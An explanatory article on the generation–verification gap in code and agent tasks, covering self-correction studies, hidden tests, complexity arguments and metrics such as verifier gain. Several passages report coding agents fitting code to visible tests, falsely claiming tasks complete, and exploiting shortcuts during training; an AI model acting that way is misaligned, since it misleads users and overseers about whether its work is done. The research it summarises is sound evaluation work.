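# The Generation–Verification Gap for Code and Agent Tasks

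## Producing, checking and repairing a solution

The generation–verification gap is the advantage that a large language model supposedly has at judging solutions over producing them. The term also refers to a measured quantity, the gain in average quality from using a checker's scores to filter or reweight a model's outputs. The idea matters for programming because language models now write code and also report whether it works. If a model writes a function and reports that it is correct, is that judgment better than the code?

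If checking a solution is easier than producing one, a model that often writes faulty code could still catch many of the faults. But Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked why a model that can correct its answer did not give the correct answer to begin with.

Coding models of late 2025 overestimated their own work. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) compared models' estimates of their chance of success with their actual success rates, which were 35% for GPT-5.2 Codex, 22% for Gemini 3 Pro and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. All three models' estimates were too high, both before they started a task and after they finished it, and adversarial review did not eliminate the overconfidence. Overconfident estimates can still distinguish good programs from bad ones, for example if a model gives its good programs a 90%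 chance of success and its bad ones 60%.

### A small task with an easy mistake

Suppose a model is asked to remove the duplicates from a Python list called `xs`, keeping the items in the order they first appeared. The model proposes `list(set(xs))`, which converts the list to a set, a collection that holds each item only once, and then back to a list.

The expression removes the duplicates but doesn't guarantee their order, since according to the Python documentation a set records neither the position of its elements nor the order in which they were inserted. The mistake is easy to make. In a message to Python's issue tracker, Dominik V. pointed out that Python's own FAQ ends its answer on removing duplicates with the same expression, which he thought was "by far the most useful solution" there. It may well be for the FAQ's question, which doesn't mention order, but the model was given a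 slightly different task.

### Four abilities

Writing a working expression for the task can require four abilities: producing a solution, accepting or rejecting it, locating the fault and repairing it. Accepting or rejecting a solution takes only a yes or a no. Locating the fault means identifying `set` as the step that loses the order. Repairing it means writing something better, such as `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`. The Renegade Coder's *How to Remove Duplicates from a List in Python* suggests this replacement for Python 3.7 and later, where dictionaries keep insertion order.

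For language models, it is a mistake to treat producing, checking and repairing a solution as one ability, as discussions of "self-correction" often do. The habit is understandable, because a competent programmer who can do one of these on a task this small can usually do them all.

In an example from *Fight Fire with Fire* (2024), ChatGPT wrote faulty code and, when asked directly, answered that the code was correct. When asked instead for a test report on the same code, it correctly answered that the code did not do what the task required, but explained the fault wrongly. The verdict would have been useful to a programmer, but the explanation would have led them to look for the fault in the wrong place.

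Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest early experiment comparing how well models locate errors with how well they repair them, in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step answers that Google's PaLM 2 had given to five kinds of puzzle, with the first wrong step, if any, labelled in each. A model then had to name that step or report that there was none. GPT-4, the best of five models, was right for 52.87% of the answers, and PaLM 2 for 24.65% at best. The researchers then told PaLM 2 where the first error was and had it redo its work from there. This corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle, compared with 5% to 22% when they picked the location at random.

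Even on the puzzle with the highest repair rate, more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong, and the puzzles (sorting words, tracking shuffled objects) are artificial. But the random baseline shows that knowing the location of the mistake helped, and PaLM 2 could seldom find it unaided.

One of the answers also shows why judging the result differs from judging the steps. PaLM 2 had to put four words in alphabetical order. It dropped "hypochlorite" at its fourth step but still finished with all four words in the right order. A judge should therefore accept the answer but still find fault with the working.

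*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) showed that models struggled to find the first wrong step in students' wrong answers to mathematics problems, even when given the reference solution.

### Coding agents and hidden tests

A coding agent, such as Claude Code, Codex or Cursor, is a language model that works in a loop, editing files, running commands and receiving their output. The model can use this output to check its work, and it also decides when the work is done and the loop ends.

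Most benchmarks use hidden tests to determine whether an agent has completed its task. These are grading tests, or checks on the final state of the machine, that the agent does not see. The standard can be strict. *SWE-Bench Mobile* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app development, counts a task as solved only if every test case passes, so an agent that passes nine out of ten has failed the task.

Hiding the test cases matters because an agent can fit its work to any cases it sees. *AgentSWE* (2026) graded coding agents on cases they had not seen, and reports that the agents fitted their solutions to the visible cases and delivered programs that looked complete but did not work. The agents also claimed to have completed things when their own records showed otherwise.

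Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, show a session in which an agent uses all four abilities within a few lines. The agent, running on the model GLM-5.2, had to complete a proof that addition gives the same result in either order. The proof was in Coq, a language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs. The agent wrote a proof and ran the compiler, which returned an error at line 13. The agent worked out from the message that it had used one of its assumptions in the wrong direction. It rewrote that step, compiled again without an error, and stopped.

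Luo and colleagues use "candidate" to mean the first complete solution that the agent has in place, whether or not it is correct. Here, the candidate is the full proof before the agent ran the compiler on it. Luo and colleagues rebuild each candidate in a fresh environment and run the official grader on it, so they know whether the agent was checking a correct solution.

In that session, the compiler rejected the code and did much of the work of locating what was wrong. The model had to write the code, think of running the compiler, and make the repair.

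In agents too, skill at rejecting wrong solutions does not guarantee skill at repairing them. In the same study, an agent running Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, detected errors in 71.53% of its wrong candidates but repaired only 25.35% of those. GPT-5.5 detected fewer, 49.60%, but repaired 75.46% of what it detected. These detection rates don't show that the small model is the better judge, because each agent checked its own candidates, and a stronger model avoids crude mistakes, so those it does make are probably subtler. Ranking the two by detection alone would still be misleading in practice, since GPT-5.5 ultimately solved 78.65% of its tasks and the small model solved 38.20%.

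### What a check has to go on

A check can rest on three kinds of evidence. The weakest is reading, where the judge sees only the task and the code. Execution feedback is what running the code produces, such as outputs, error messages and test results. A sound verifier is a program that accepts only solutions that are correct by the formal statement of the task. The Coq compiler is a sound verifier for proofs, provided that the file contains no placeholders for missing steps and nobody has altered the theorem.

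Huang and colleagues mainly distinguish feedback that comes from the model alone from outside feedback, in which they include feedback from people, other models and tools. This distinction is a little blurred in practice. Luo and colleagues do not count an agent's bare statement that its work looks correct as a check, but they do count printing a file the agent has just produced and looking for a required property, because the agent has then obtained evidence from its environment.

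What would each kind of evidence reveal about `list(set(xs))`?

A reader who knows that sets do not preserve order, and remembers that the task requires it, can reject the candidate, name the fault and write the repair without running anything. Someone who checks only whether the duplicates are removed will accept the candidate.

Execution feedback depends on a test's input and its expected output, the result a correct program should produce. The table shows three possible tests applied to the faulty candidate and the correct repair.

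| Input | Expected output | `list(set(xs))` | `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `[1,1,2]` | `[1,2]` | returns `[1,2]`, passes | returns `[1,2]`, passes |
| `[3,1,3]` | `[3,1]` | returns `[1,3]`, fails | returns `[3,1]`, passes |
| `[3,1,3]` | `[1,3]` (wrong) | returns `[1,3]`, passes | returns `[3,1]`, fails |

The candidate passes on `[1,1,2]` by luck. In the standard version of Python, small whole numbers like these come out of a set in ascending order, and the input was already in ascending order. As steven.daprano (2020) explained on the Python issue tracker, "unordered" means that the language guarantees no particular order. The elements still come out in some order, which may happen to be the one the test requires. The input `[3,1,3]` exposes the fault because it is not in ascending order.

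The bottom row is the worst case. The test's expected result is wrong, perhaps because whoever wrote it ran the faulty candidate and copied the output. The faulty candidate therefore passes and the correct repair fails, so an agent that trusted the test would throw away a good fix. Wrong expected outputs are a hazard when a model writes its own tests.

Something very close to this example happened in a standard benchmark. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) describes a ChatGPT function that was meant to return the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. The function sorted the elements but then converted the sorted list to a set, which doesn't preserve order. It passed all the benchmark's own tests, but failed when the researchers added an input in which both lists were `[6,8,1]`. So hidden tests can miss faults too, and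 "solved" on a benchmark means only that the solution passed the benchmark's tests.

A sound verifier would need a formal statement of the task: for every list, the output contains each distinct item exactly once, in order of first appearance. Python does not guarantee that sets keep that order, so no proof exists for `list(set(xs))`. The verifier would reject it whatever tests it had passed, without needing an input that exposes the error. Liu and colleagues agree that formal verification would be ideal, but explain that benchmarks use tests because formal verification is hard even in specialised domains and no general verifier exists for arbitrary programming problems.

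The formal statement also has to match what the person who set the task meant by "the original order", which a proof cannot establish. If that person had wanted to keep the last copy of each item, the correct result for `[3,1,3]` would be `[1,3]`.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A check that ends in a verdict can err by accepting a wrong solution (a false acceptance) or rejecting a correct one (a false rejection). The table shows the four combinations of solution and verdict, with approximate numbers per 100 GPT-5.5 candidates, calculated from the rates Luo and colleagues report for 89 command-line tasks. "Accepts" here means that the agent's own first round of checks found no error.

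| | Check accepts | Check rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Candidate is correct** | correct acceptance: 45 | false rejection: 4 |
| **Candidate is wrong** | false acceptance: 25 | correct rejection: 25 |

The check on the remaining candidate gave no usable result. The numbers are less reliable than they look because language models labelled the outcomes of the checks. On 20 sessions that people had reviewed by hand, these models got between 77% and 87% right.

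The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that the check accepts, here about 25 out of 50. The false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, about 4 out of 49. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that accepts every solution has a false rejection rate of zero, and one that rejects every solution has a false acceptance rate of zero.

In the table, this one agent's judgment was better than its code. About 49% of its candidates were correct, compared with 64% of those that passed its own checks. More than a third of its approvals were therefore wrong.

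After a false acceptance, an agent stops and hands over faulty work, while after a false rejection it starts changing correct code and may break it. Sometimes the wording of the request alone can change the verdict. In *Fight Fire with Fire*, ChatGPT approved a correct function it had written when the researchers asked directly, but rejected the same function when they asked for a test report.

How much to trust an approval depends on the generator as well as the check. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest model that Luo and colleagues tested, caught nearly 70% of its wrong candidates, a larger share than GPT-5.5 caught. Yet only about 30% of the candidates it passed were correct, because 88% of its candidates were wrong to begin with and the wrong ones it missed outnumbered the correct ones.

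## Why checking is expected to be easier than solving

Researchers who expect a language model to catch its own mistakes seldom say why it should. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, complained that the assumption is "never explicitly justified". In his view it rests either on an analogy with people or on a nod to computational complexity, the study of how much work problems require. Written out in full, the complexity argument has four premises:

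1. For many problems, a solution is cheaper to check than to find.
2. A model's success rate follows that difference in cost, so it judges solutions correctly more often than it produces correct ones.
3. Programming and agent tasks are problems of this kind.
4. Whoever does the checking has the evidence that the check needs.

Only the claim about computation is close to mathematics. The others are about models and software, and any of them could be false even if the mathematics is correct.

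### Colouring a graph and following a plan

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, chose test problems where it is easy to see that checking takes less work than solving. One is graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some joined by lines, and the task is to give each point one of a fixed number of colours so that no two joined points share a colour.

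With three colours, a graph of 20 points has 3^20 possible colourings, or about 3.5 billion. Some algorithms avoid trying most of them, but the worst-case running time of every known algorithm still grows faster than any fixed power of the number of points. Checking a proposed colouring is much less work. A program compares the colours at the two ends of each line, which Stechly and colleagues do in a single loop. Their graphs are planar (they can be drawn without any lines crossing), and a planar graph with 20 points has at most 54 lines, so checking takes at most 54 comparisons. Adding a 21st point would triple the number of colourings but raise the maximum number of comparisons only to 57.

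Planning problems are similar. In Blocksworld, a standard test for planning programs, the solver receives a starting arrangement of blocks, a goal, and a few permitted actions, each with conditions that must hold before it. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is beside them, and the goal is to have A on B. A plan that starts by picking up A fails because C is on top of it, but one that moves C to the table, picks up A and stacks it on B succeeds. The checker only has to follow the actions in order, test each action's conditions, and compare the final arrangement with the goal. This work grows with the length of the plan, and some plans are very long. Moving a Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, for example, takes at least 1,048,575 moves.

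Graph colouring belongs to NP, the class of problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class P contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that some problems with quickly checkable solutions cannot be solved quickly. Nobody has proved this, so *The Future of Facts* (2026) slightly overstates the case when it calls generation "provably harder" than checking for many problems.

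By definition, NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, a post on a forum for AI alignment researchers, points out that the lesson of P and NP is only that "among problems for which verification is easy, verification is easier than generation". The post's counterexample is the task of writing a program that eventually stops, or halts. Such a program is easy to write, but no general procedure can determine whether any given program will halt.

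The analogy with people has a similar limitation. One commenter under the post said that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one. Another replied that this is true only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. Checking is easier, then, when the checker can tolerate some false acceptances.

### One program and all programs

Complexity classes describe how the computation needed for the worst cases grows as problems get larger. They imply very little about a single problem of a given size. A graph of 20 points with no lines is trivial to colour, even though it is in the same class of problem as the hardest graph of 20 points. A request to a coding agent is also a single problem of a given size, and the difficulty seldom lies in searching through billions of candidates, since programmers don't find a function like `dict.fromkeys` by eliminating the alternatives.

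Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, seems to pose a greater problem for checking. It concerns properties of what a program does rather than of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. One such property is removing the duplicates from every list of whole numbers while keeping the order.

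No procedure can tell, for every program, whether it removes duplicates correctly. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program P eventually stops. We could write a new program that runs P, ignores its output, and then returns `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`. The new program is correct if P stops, but if P runs forever, it never returns anything and is therefore wrong. Checking the new program would thus reveal whether P stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

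Programs can still be checked in some ways. A procedure can reject every program it cannot prove correct, though it will also reject some correct ones. A person can prove that one particular program is correct. The program's author can also supply a proof, so that only the proof needs checking. Another commenter on the forum post noted that there is no general way to decide whether a program computes a given function, but it is easy to check whether a given text proves that it does. The Coq compiler checks proofs of this kind. An agent that has to check its own program can also make the check easier by writing plain code.

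In practice, all that carries over from the theorem is that it is easier to show that a program is wrong than to show that it is right. The single input `[3,1,3]` was enough to show that `list(set(xs))` was wrong, but no number of passed tests covers every list. In a talk titled *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike argued that evaluation is easier than generation. He gave the example that when a model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than they could have found it. This is plausible, but an agent deciding whether to stop has to establish that no serious bug remains, and it can't do that by confirming reported bugs.

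Unlike many puzzles, programming tasks also have many correct answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has exactly one correct answer, checking is at most about as hard as solving, because anyone who can produce the answer can compare a proposed one against it. When there are many correct answers, this comparison no longer works. Producing a correct answer gets easier, but judging borderline ones may not. For example, there are endlessly many correct programs for removing duplicates, and a model that can write one of them can't necessarily tell whether a differently written program is correct.

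### From the cost of a check to a model's success rate

Suppose all this goes well and the task is one that a short procedure can check. Would a language model check it reliably?

Complexity theory counts the steps of a procedure and assumes that each is carried out correctly, so a check with few steps can still be unreliable when a model performs it. Suppose a model compares the colours at the ends of a line correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors. It would wrongly reject a correct colouring of the graph with 54 lines about 42% of the time, because it has to get all 54 comparisons right. The Python loop performs the same comparisons without error. The real error rate of any given model may be much lower than 1%, and its errors are unlikely to be independent.

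Stechly and colleagues object to the premise more broadly. They think a task's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a language model's performance, especially if the model works by approximate retrieval, reconstructing likely text from patterns in its training data. Such a model would produce a plausible plan or verdict without searching for a plan or tracing its actions, so there is no reason to expect its success rates to depend on how much computation those steps require. In their experiments on GPT-4, self-critique mostly made the results worse.

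Kambhampati's group found some evidence for the objection when it renamed the actions and objects in planning problems. Renaming doesn't change how hard a problem is to solve or check, and ordinary planning programs had no trouble with the new names. But GPT-4's success rate, which had reached 30% in Blocksworld, "plummeted precipitously", so something other than complexity was affecting it. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and current models may not be as sensitive to names. The test also covered only producing plans, so it can't show that checking them is just as fragile.

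*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers a theoretical intuition for why checking should be easier, based on how the models work. It treats a reasoning task as building a chain of deductions. A model that writes one word at a time has to keep the whole chain coherent while producing it, whereas a checker only has to confirm that each step is valid. As in the colouring example, however, the checker has to judge the steps correctly, and in the experiment by Tyen and colleagues, GPT-4 did so only about half the time.

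A gap can also arise without search, because it is often easier to recognise a name in a list than to recall it. *The Future of Facts* distinguishes this factual gap from the computational one. Both may play a part in programming. A model that failed to think of `dict.fromkeys` might still recognise it as suitable on seeing it. But recognition only helps with what the model already partly knows. To check a claimed date, for example, it needs to know something about the date. Researchers have since measured the gap both on Sudoku, where the rules are enough to check an answer, and on trivia questions, where checking requires factual knowledge.

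Models may even be relatively better at producing work than at judging it. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) proposed that generative models acquire the ability to produce expert-like work without a matching ability to understand it. They hypothesized that if a person and a model produce work of equal quality on some task, the person will do noticeably better on tests of understanding. They tested understanding by asking models to pick the correct response from several candidates and to answer questions about text the models had written themselves.

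On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 outperformed people at producing responses but did worse than people at picking the right one. Both models showed this pattern on 7 of those datasets. GPT-4 chose the correct summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong summaries were about unrelated topics, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. This should concern anyone who relies on a capable coding model to catch its own mistakes, which are probably subtle.

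Still, the paper shows only that models judged worse than people with similar output would, and such models could still judge better than they produce. On image tasks, the judging models were more accurate than the generating models, but West and colleagues counted the result in favour of their hypothesis because people judged better than either. None of the tasks involved code.

West and colleagues suggest that models may check poorly because training rewards them directly for reproducing text, and encourages understanding only where it helps them do so. If so, the best defense of models as checkers is that their weakness may be a gap in the training, and developers could train them to check.

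A small experiment in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) supports the reply by showing that training can teach a single network to check solutions without teaching it to produce them. It used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. Such routes are hard to find in general but easy to check. The experiment trained versions of Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, on pairs of routes, one valid and one invalid. Some versions scored a route by comparing the probability the model assigned to it with the probability assigned before training. These versions learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones but did not learn to generate valid ones.

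The experiment used an artificial task for which a short program can label as many routes as training requires. Code tasks also need a source of labels. If the labels come from tests, the model learns to predict what those tests accept, including incorrect code that they miss. Training can also improve solving, so showing that checking can be trained does not establish whether a model will be better at checking or solving.

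### Is software cheap to check?

Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) is the best-known recent argument that checking can be easier than solving. Wei's examples include Sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check, and Instagram, which took a team of engineers years to write, although any layperson can quickly see whether the website works.

The Instagram example is less convincing than it looks. A layperson can see that a photograph uploads and appears, but not whether the site stores passwords safely or will still work with a million simultaneous users, and much of those years of engineering went into such problems. Wei also counts some data-processing programs among the tasks that take as long to check as to solve, because following another person's code is as much work as writing it. One difference between his two software examples is that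 the layperson can use the website, whereas the reader of the data-processing program has only the code.

Wei's remedy is to do some of the work in advance. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition mathematics problem, and with tests that cover enough cases, a machine can check a program in seconds. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, works this way. Somebody still has to decide what the correct outputs are, though. That effort is worthwhile for an exercise that thousands of people will attempt, but it is harder to justify when an agent has written one program for one user.

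The essay is mainly about training. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the more verifiable a task is, the more easily developers can train AI to solve it. He lists five conditions that make a task suitable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of a check correlates closely with quality, and solutions can be ranked. If he is right, training will improve solving fastest on the tasks that are easiest to check, so the advantage at checking may shrink where the complexity argument implies it should be largest.

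The people who train a model may be able to verify a task that the model itself cannot verify while working on it. The blog post *rethinking verifiability* separates tasks that come with their own tests from tasks that can be checked only with privileged information, such as an answer key. Hidden tests are privileged information, so the premise that the checker has the necessary evidence holds for the benchmark's grader but not for the agent, even when both are checking the same code.

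*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) makes a comparable point by comparing missing context to a certificate in NP, which is extra information that makes an answer quick to check. For some tasks, an answer that nobody could check from the request alone becomes easy to check once the context is supplied. The paper cautions that this is not a formal equivalence, but the comparison describes everyday programming quite well. The missing context may be only a few words, such as "Keep the last copy of each item". Given that instruction, a checker can immediately reject `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))`, which keeps the first copy.

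### What the user wanted

In *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026), Alibaba's Qwen team argued that coding agents now produce complex candidate solutions fairly easily, and that reliably verifying those solutions has become harder than producing them. Their main reason is that every verifier is a proxy for what the user intended. Tests, scoring guides and model judges each capture only part of that intention, and users often cannot state all of it themselves until a counterexample reveals what they left out.

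The duplicate-removal task contains a counterexample of this kind. `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` works for numbers and words, but it stops with an error if the items of `xs` are themselves lists, because Python does not allow a list as a dictionary key. The program therefore fails a formal statement that begins "for every list" but satisfies one that begins "for every list of numbers". The user most likely never considered which one they meant, and even a perfect verifier for either statement could not determine that.

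In a footnote, the team cites Rice's theorem as independent support for an inversion, but the support is weak. The theorem was just as true when programmers wrote everything by hand, so it cannot explain why checking would recently have become harder than solving. It also applies to exactly stated properties, whereas the team's complaint is that intentions are not stated exactly.

The paper's measurements show that verifying is hard. The team built a judge, a model that could explore a project's files and run commands, to assess whether the tests for a programming task matched its written instructions. Even with the reference solution, the judge scored 81 out of 100 against human labels on a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 91 for judging whether the instructions were clear. Some tests passed only if the output reproduced typos from the original code. Some instructions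 referred to private Slack discussions that no solver could read.

The team also used models to judge whole code repositories that other models had written from a description. Given up to four candidates per task, the best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, picked the one that did best on the original project's tests in 70.4% of cases, which is well above chance but far from reliable.

The paper reports no experiment that compares a model's success at solving tasks with its success at judging solutions to the same tasks, so it argues for the inversion without demonstrating it. The team is also mostly concerned with training, where a model learns to exploit any difference between the tests and the intention. In one training run, on average 28.57% of attempts at three benchmarks passed the tests while showing signs of a shortcut, such as looking up the original fix online. When the team penalised such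 behaviour during training, the figure was 0.56%. These figures don't measure how often the code was faulty. A fix copied from the original project may work perfectly well for the user, even though it is a bad basis for rewarding a model in training.

Wei and the Qwen team disagree less than their slogans suggest. Wei's first condition is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, while the Qwen team is writing about tasks where nobody has written that down. Checking a solution against a formal statement can take little compute and be conclusive, as it is for a graph colouring, but checking it against what the user wanted also requires information about the user. An agent without that information can't make up for the lack by checking more carefully.

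The Qwen team's data partly show how often the difference matters. The team collected conversations in which senior engineers at the company used a coding assistant for their daily work, and had a model label each reply by the engineers. After the opening request, 20% of the replies were negative. Of these, 56.6% concerned errors in execution and 21.1% concerned misunderstandings of the request. The model may have mislabeled some replies, and engineers can only complain about what they notice. Still, execution errors, many of which running the code might have revealed, seem to cause more of the trouble than misunderstandings do. Misunderstandings are harder for an agent to catch, because tests based on its own reading of the request would repeat the misreading.

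## How the gap is defined and measured

Whether a model judges better than it produces depends partly on what researchers measure. They can measure how much a model's answers improve after a verifier filters them, or how often the verifier's verdicts are right, and the two measures can support opposite conclusions about the same model. An agent that has written one program and must decide whether to rewrite it needs a separate calculation, because neither measure describes that case.

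### The gain from filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation–verification gap while studying self-improvement, in which a model answers each problem many times, scores its own answers, and then trains on those it scored highly. Their definition compares the answers before and after the scores take effect:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

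Here f is the generator, g is the verifier, and J is average quality over a set of problems. If every answer is either right or wrong, J is accuracy. Reweighting multiplies each answer's probability by a weight that depends on its score, then rescales the probabilities for each problem so that they add up to one. The simplest weights are one for scores above a threshold and zero for the rest, which discards the low-scoring answers. If the generator and verifier are the same model, the gap measures self-verification.

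Suppose a model answers a problem 100 times and is right 40 times. A verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 36 correct answers and 18 wrong ones. Of those 54 answers, 66.7% are correct, compared with 40% before, so the gap is 26.7 percentage points.

Even a weak verifier can produce a positive gap. Song and colleagues point out that the gap is positive if the weights correlate positively with correctness on every problem. A verifier that only accepts or rejects meets this condition if it accepts a larger share of the correct answers than of the wrong ones. One that accepts 95% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones would meet it, but would raise the same model's accuracy by only 1.3 points.

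A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the room left for improvement and averages the results. In the example, the room left is 60 points, so the relative gap is 26.7/60, or 44.4%, which is the share of the error rate that filtering removed.

Dividing by the remaining room for improvement has a side effect, which the table illustrates using three hypothetical generators and the same verifier, with the same error rates, for each.

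| Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy after filtering | Gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25.0% | 15.0 points | 16.7% |
| 40% | 66.7% | 26.7 points | 44.4% |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 64.3% |

The relative gap rises from row to row although the verifier is no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A model's relative gap could therefore grow merely because the model had become a better generator. The absolute gap is also a flawed measure, because it is small for both very weak and very strong generators. A safer way to compare two models as verifiers is to have them judge the same answers.

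### Verifier gain and unlimited resampling

In a comparison of 37 models, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, introduced a closely related measure:

verifier gain = precision − solver accuracy

Solver accuracy is the share of all generated solutions that are correct, and precision is the share of accepted solutions that are correct. If p is the solver's accuracy, t is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and e is its false acceptance rate, then

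precision = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·e)

In the example, this is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.18), so the precision is 66.7% and the verifier gain is again 26.7 points.

Lu and colleagues describe verifier gain as the limit of what a solver can gain from resampling, which means discarding each rejected solution and trying again until the verifier accepts one. In the example, each attempt has a 36% chance of producing a correct solution that the verifier accepts, an 18% chance of producing a wrong solution that it accepts, and a 46% chance of producing a solution that it rejects. A rejection leads to another attempt with the same chances, so the solution the verifier eventually accepts is twice as likely to be correct as wrong. The final accuracy is therefore two thirds, which is the verifier's precision.

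In this example, a few attempts give most of the gain. If the solver stops after three attempts and returns the last one even if the verifier rejected it, its accuracy is 61.0%. With ten attempts, it is 66.6%. But verifier gain does not reflect the number of attempts needed. A much stricter verifier that accepted only 9% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones would have the same precision, but the solver would need between 18 and 19 attempts on average instead of about two. That is tolerable for arithmetic puzzles but much less so for a coding agent that works for an hour on each attempt.

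Lu and colleagues tested verifier gain on all 144 pairings of 12 models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem. It predicted the improvement from actual resampling, and the correlation was considerably stronger with ten attempts than with three.

A correlation doesn't guarantee that the predicted gain is the right size, and the prediction can be much too high when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose the solver is right 75% of the time on half the problems and 5% of the time on the other half. Its overall accuracy is still 40%, and the same verifier still gives an overall precision of 66.7%. But unlimited resampling would raise accuracy to 90% on the easy problems and only 13.6% on the hard ones, for an average of 51.8%. The gain is 11.8 points, less than half the predicted 26.7. Most accepted solutions come from the easy problems, so those problems largely determine the overall precision,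 but resampling returns one solution per problem, so the hard problems count equally in the final accuracy.

Song and colleagues avoid this difficulty by reweighting the answers separately for each problem. Verifier gain is easier to calculate because it needs only one judgment per solution and no repeated attempts. It is useful for ranking pairs of models, but it doesn't measure the improvement a user will get.

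### Why the two accuracies should not be compared

Subtracting a model's accuracy as a generator from its accuracy as a verifier can give a misleading measure of the gap, because a verifier can be highly accurate without being able to tell correct answers from wrong ones. Suppose a generator is right 10% of the time and a verifier rejects everything. The verifier's verdicts are right 90% of the time, so the measured gap is 80 percentage points, but a system that returned only approved answers would never return any.

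A useful verifier can be less accurate than this useless one. The verifier from the earlier example accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. With the same generator, it is right only 72% of the time, but filtering with it raises the share of correct answers from 10% to 25%.

A verifier that approves everything also looks accurate when the generator is strong. If 90% of the solutions are correct, it is 90% accurate, but its gain is zero. A claim that a model verifies code with 90% accuracy therefore means very little without the share of the code that was correct, and preferably both error rates.

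One partial remedy is to test the verifier on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, so that accepting or rejecting everything scores 50%. But a score of 80% on this test still can't be compared directly with a generation accuracy of 60%. Random guessing scores 50% on the verification test but usually close to 0% on generation, since a random string of characters is almost never a correct program.

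### Checking and revising one answer

Filtering needs several answers to choose from, but a coding agent more often has one program to check and edit. In that case, whether checking helps also depends on how often the agent fixes faulty programs and how often it breaks correct ones.

The condition for an improvement comes from simple arithmetic rather than from any study. Let p be the initial accuracy, d the share of wrong answers that the check detects, and r the share of detected errors that the model repairs. Let a be the false rejection rate, and b the chance that revising a correct answer breaks it. If the model revises every answer it rejects and leaves the others alone, then

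new accuracy = p + (1 − p)·d·r − p·a·b

Checking helps when (1 − p)·d·r is greater than p·a·b, so that the model repairs more wrong answers than it breaks correct ones.

Suppose the model detects 30% of its errors and repairs 30% of those it detects. It also rejects 10% of its correct answers and replaces half of those with wrong ones. The table shows what would happen on 1,000 tasks.

| | Initial accuracy 30% | Initial accuracy 90% |
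|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers at first | 700 | 100 |
| Errors detected | 210 | 30 |
| Errors repaired | 63 | 9 |
| Correct answers rejected | 30 | 90 |
| Correct answers broken | 15 | 45 |
| Change in accuracy | +4.8 points | −3.6 points |

The model checks and repairs equally well in both columns, but it loses accuracy in the second because it starts with few errors to repair and many correct answers to break. At these rates, self-critique breaks even when initial accuracy is about 64%. So findings that self-critique helps on hard problems and hurts on easy ones can both be correct.

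The assumed repair rate is within the range that Tyen and colleagues found for PaLM 2 when they gave it the location of the error, so it isn't especially pessimistic. The rates will probably change as models improve and their remaining errors become subtler.

Starting from scratch can be safer than revising. Suppose a new attempt succeeds with the same probability p as the first. It then corrects a detected error with probability p and loses a wrongly rejected correct answer with probability 1 − p. Substituting these for r and b reduces the condition to d > a, so the check only has to reject wrong answers at a higher rate than correct ones. At an initial accuracy of 90%, the model in the table would gain 1.8 points by starting again, instead of losing 3.6 by revising. The real difference probably won't match these figures exactly, because a model that has just failed a problem is likely to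 find it harder than average.

False rejections therefore matter more in revision than in unlimited resampling, where they only add time. If the check never rejects correct work, a is zero and revision can't lower accuracy, even if the model is bad at making repairs.

### Measurements on mathematics

Song and colleagues measured the filtering gap in several generations of Qwen and Llama models and in Yi-1.5. These models all date from 2024 or earlier and are now mainly of historical interest. They were base models, which are trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, because instruction training could have confounded the results. Each model answered every problem 128 times and judged each answer once.

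The researchers tried several ways of asking for the judgment. In one, the model labelled an answer "Correct" or "Incorrect", and they used the probability it gave to "Correct" as the score. In another, it wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict or a score from 1 to 10. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared two answers at a time.

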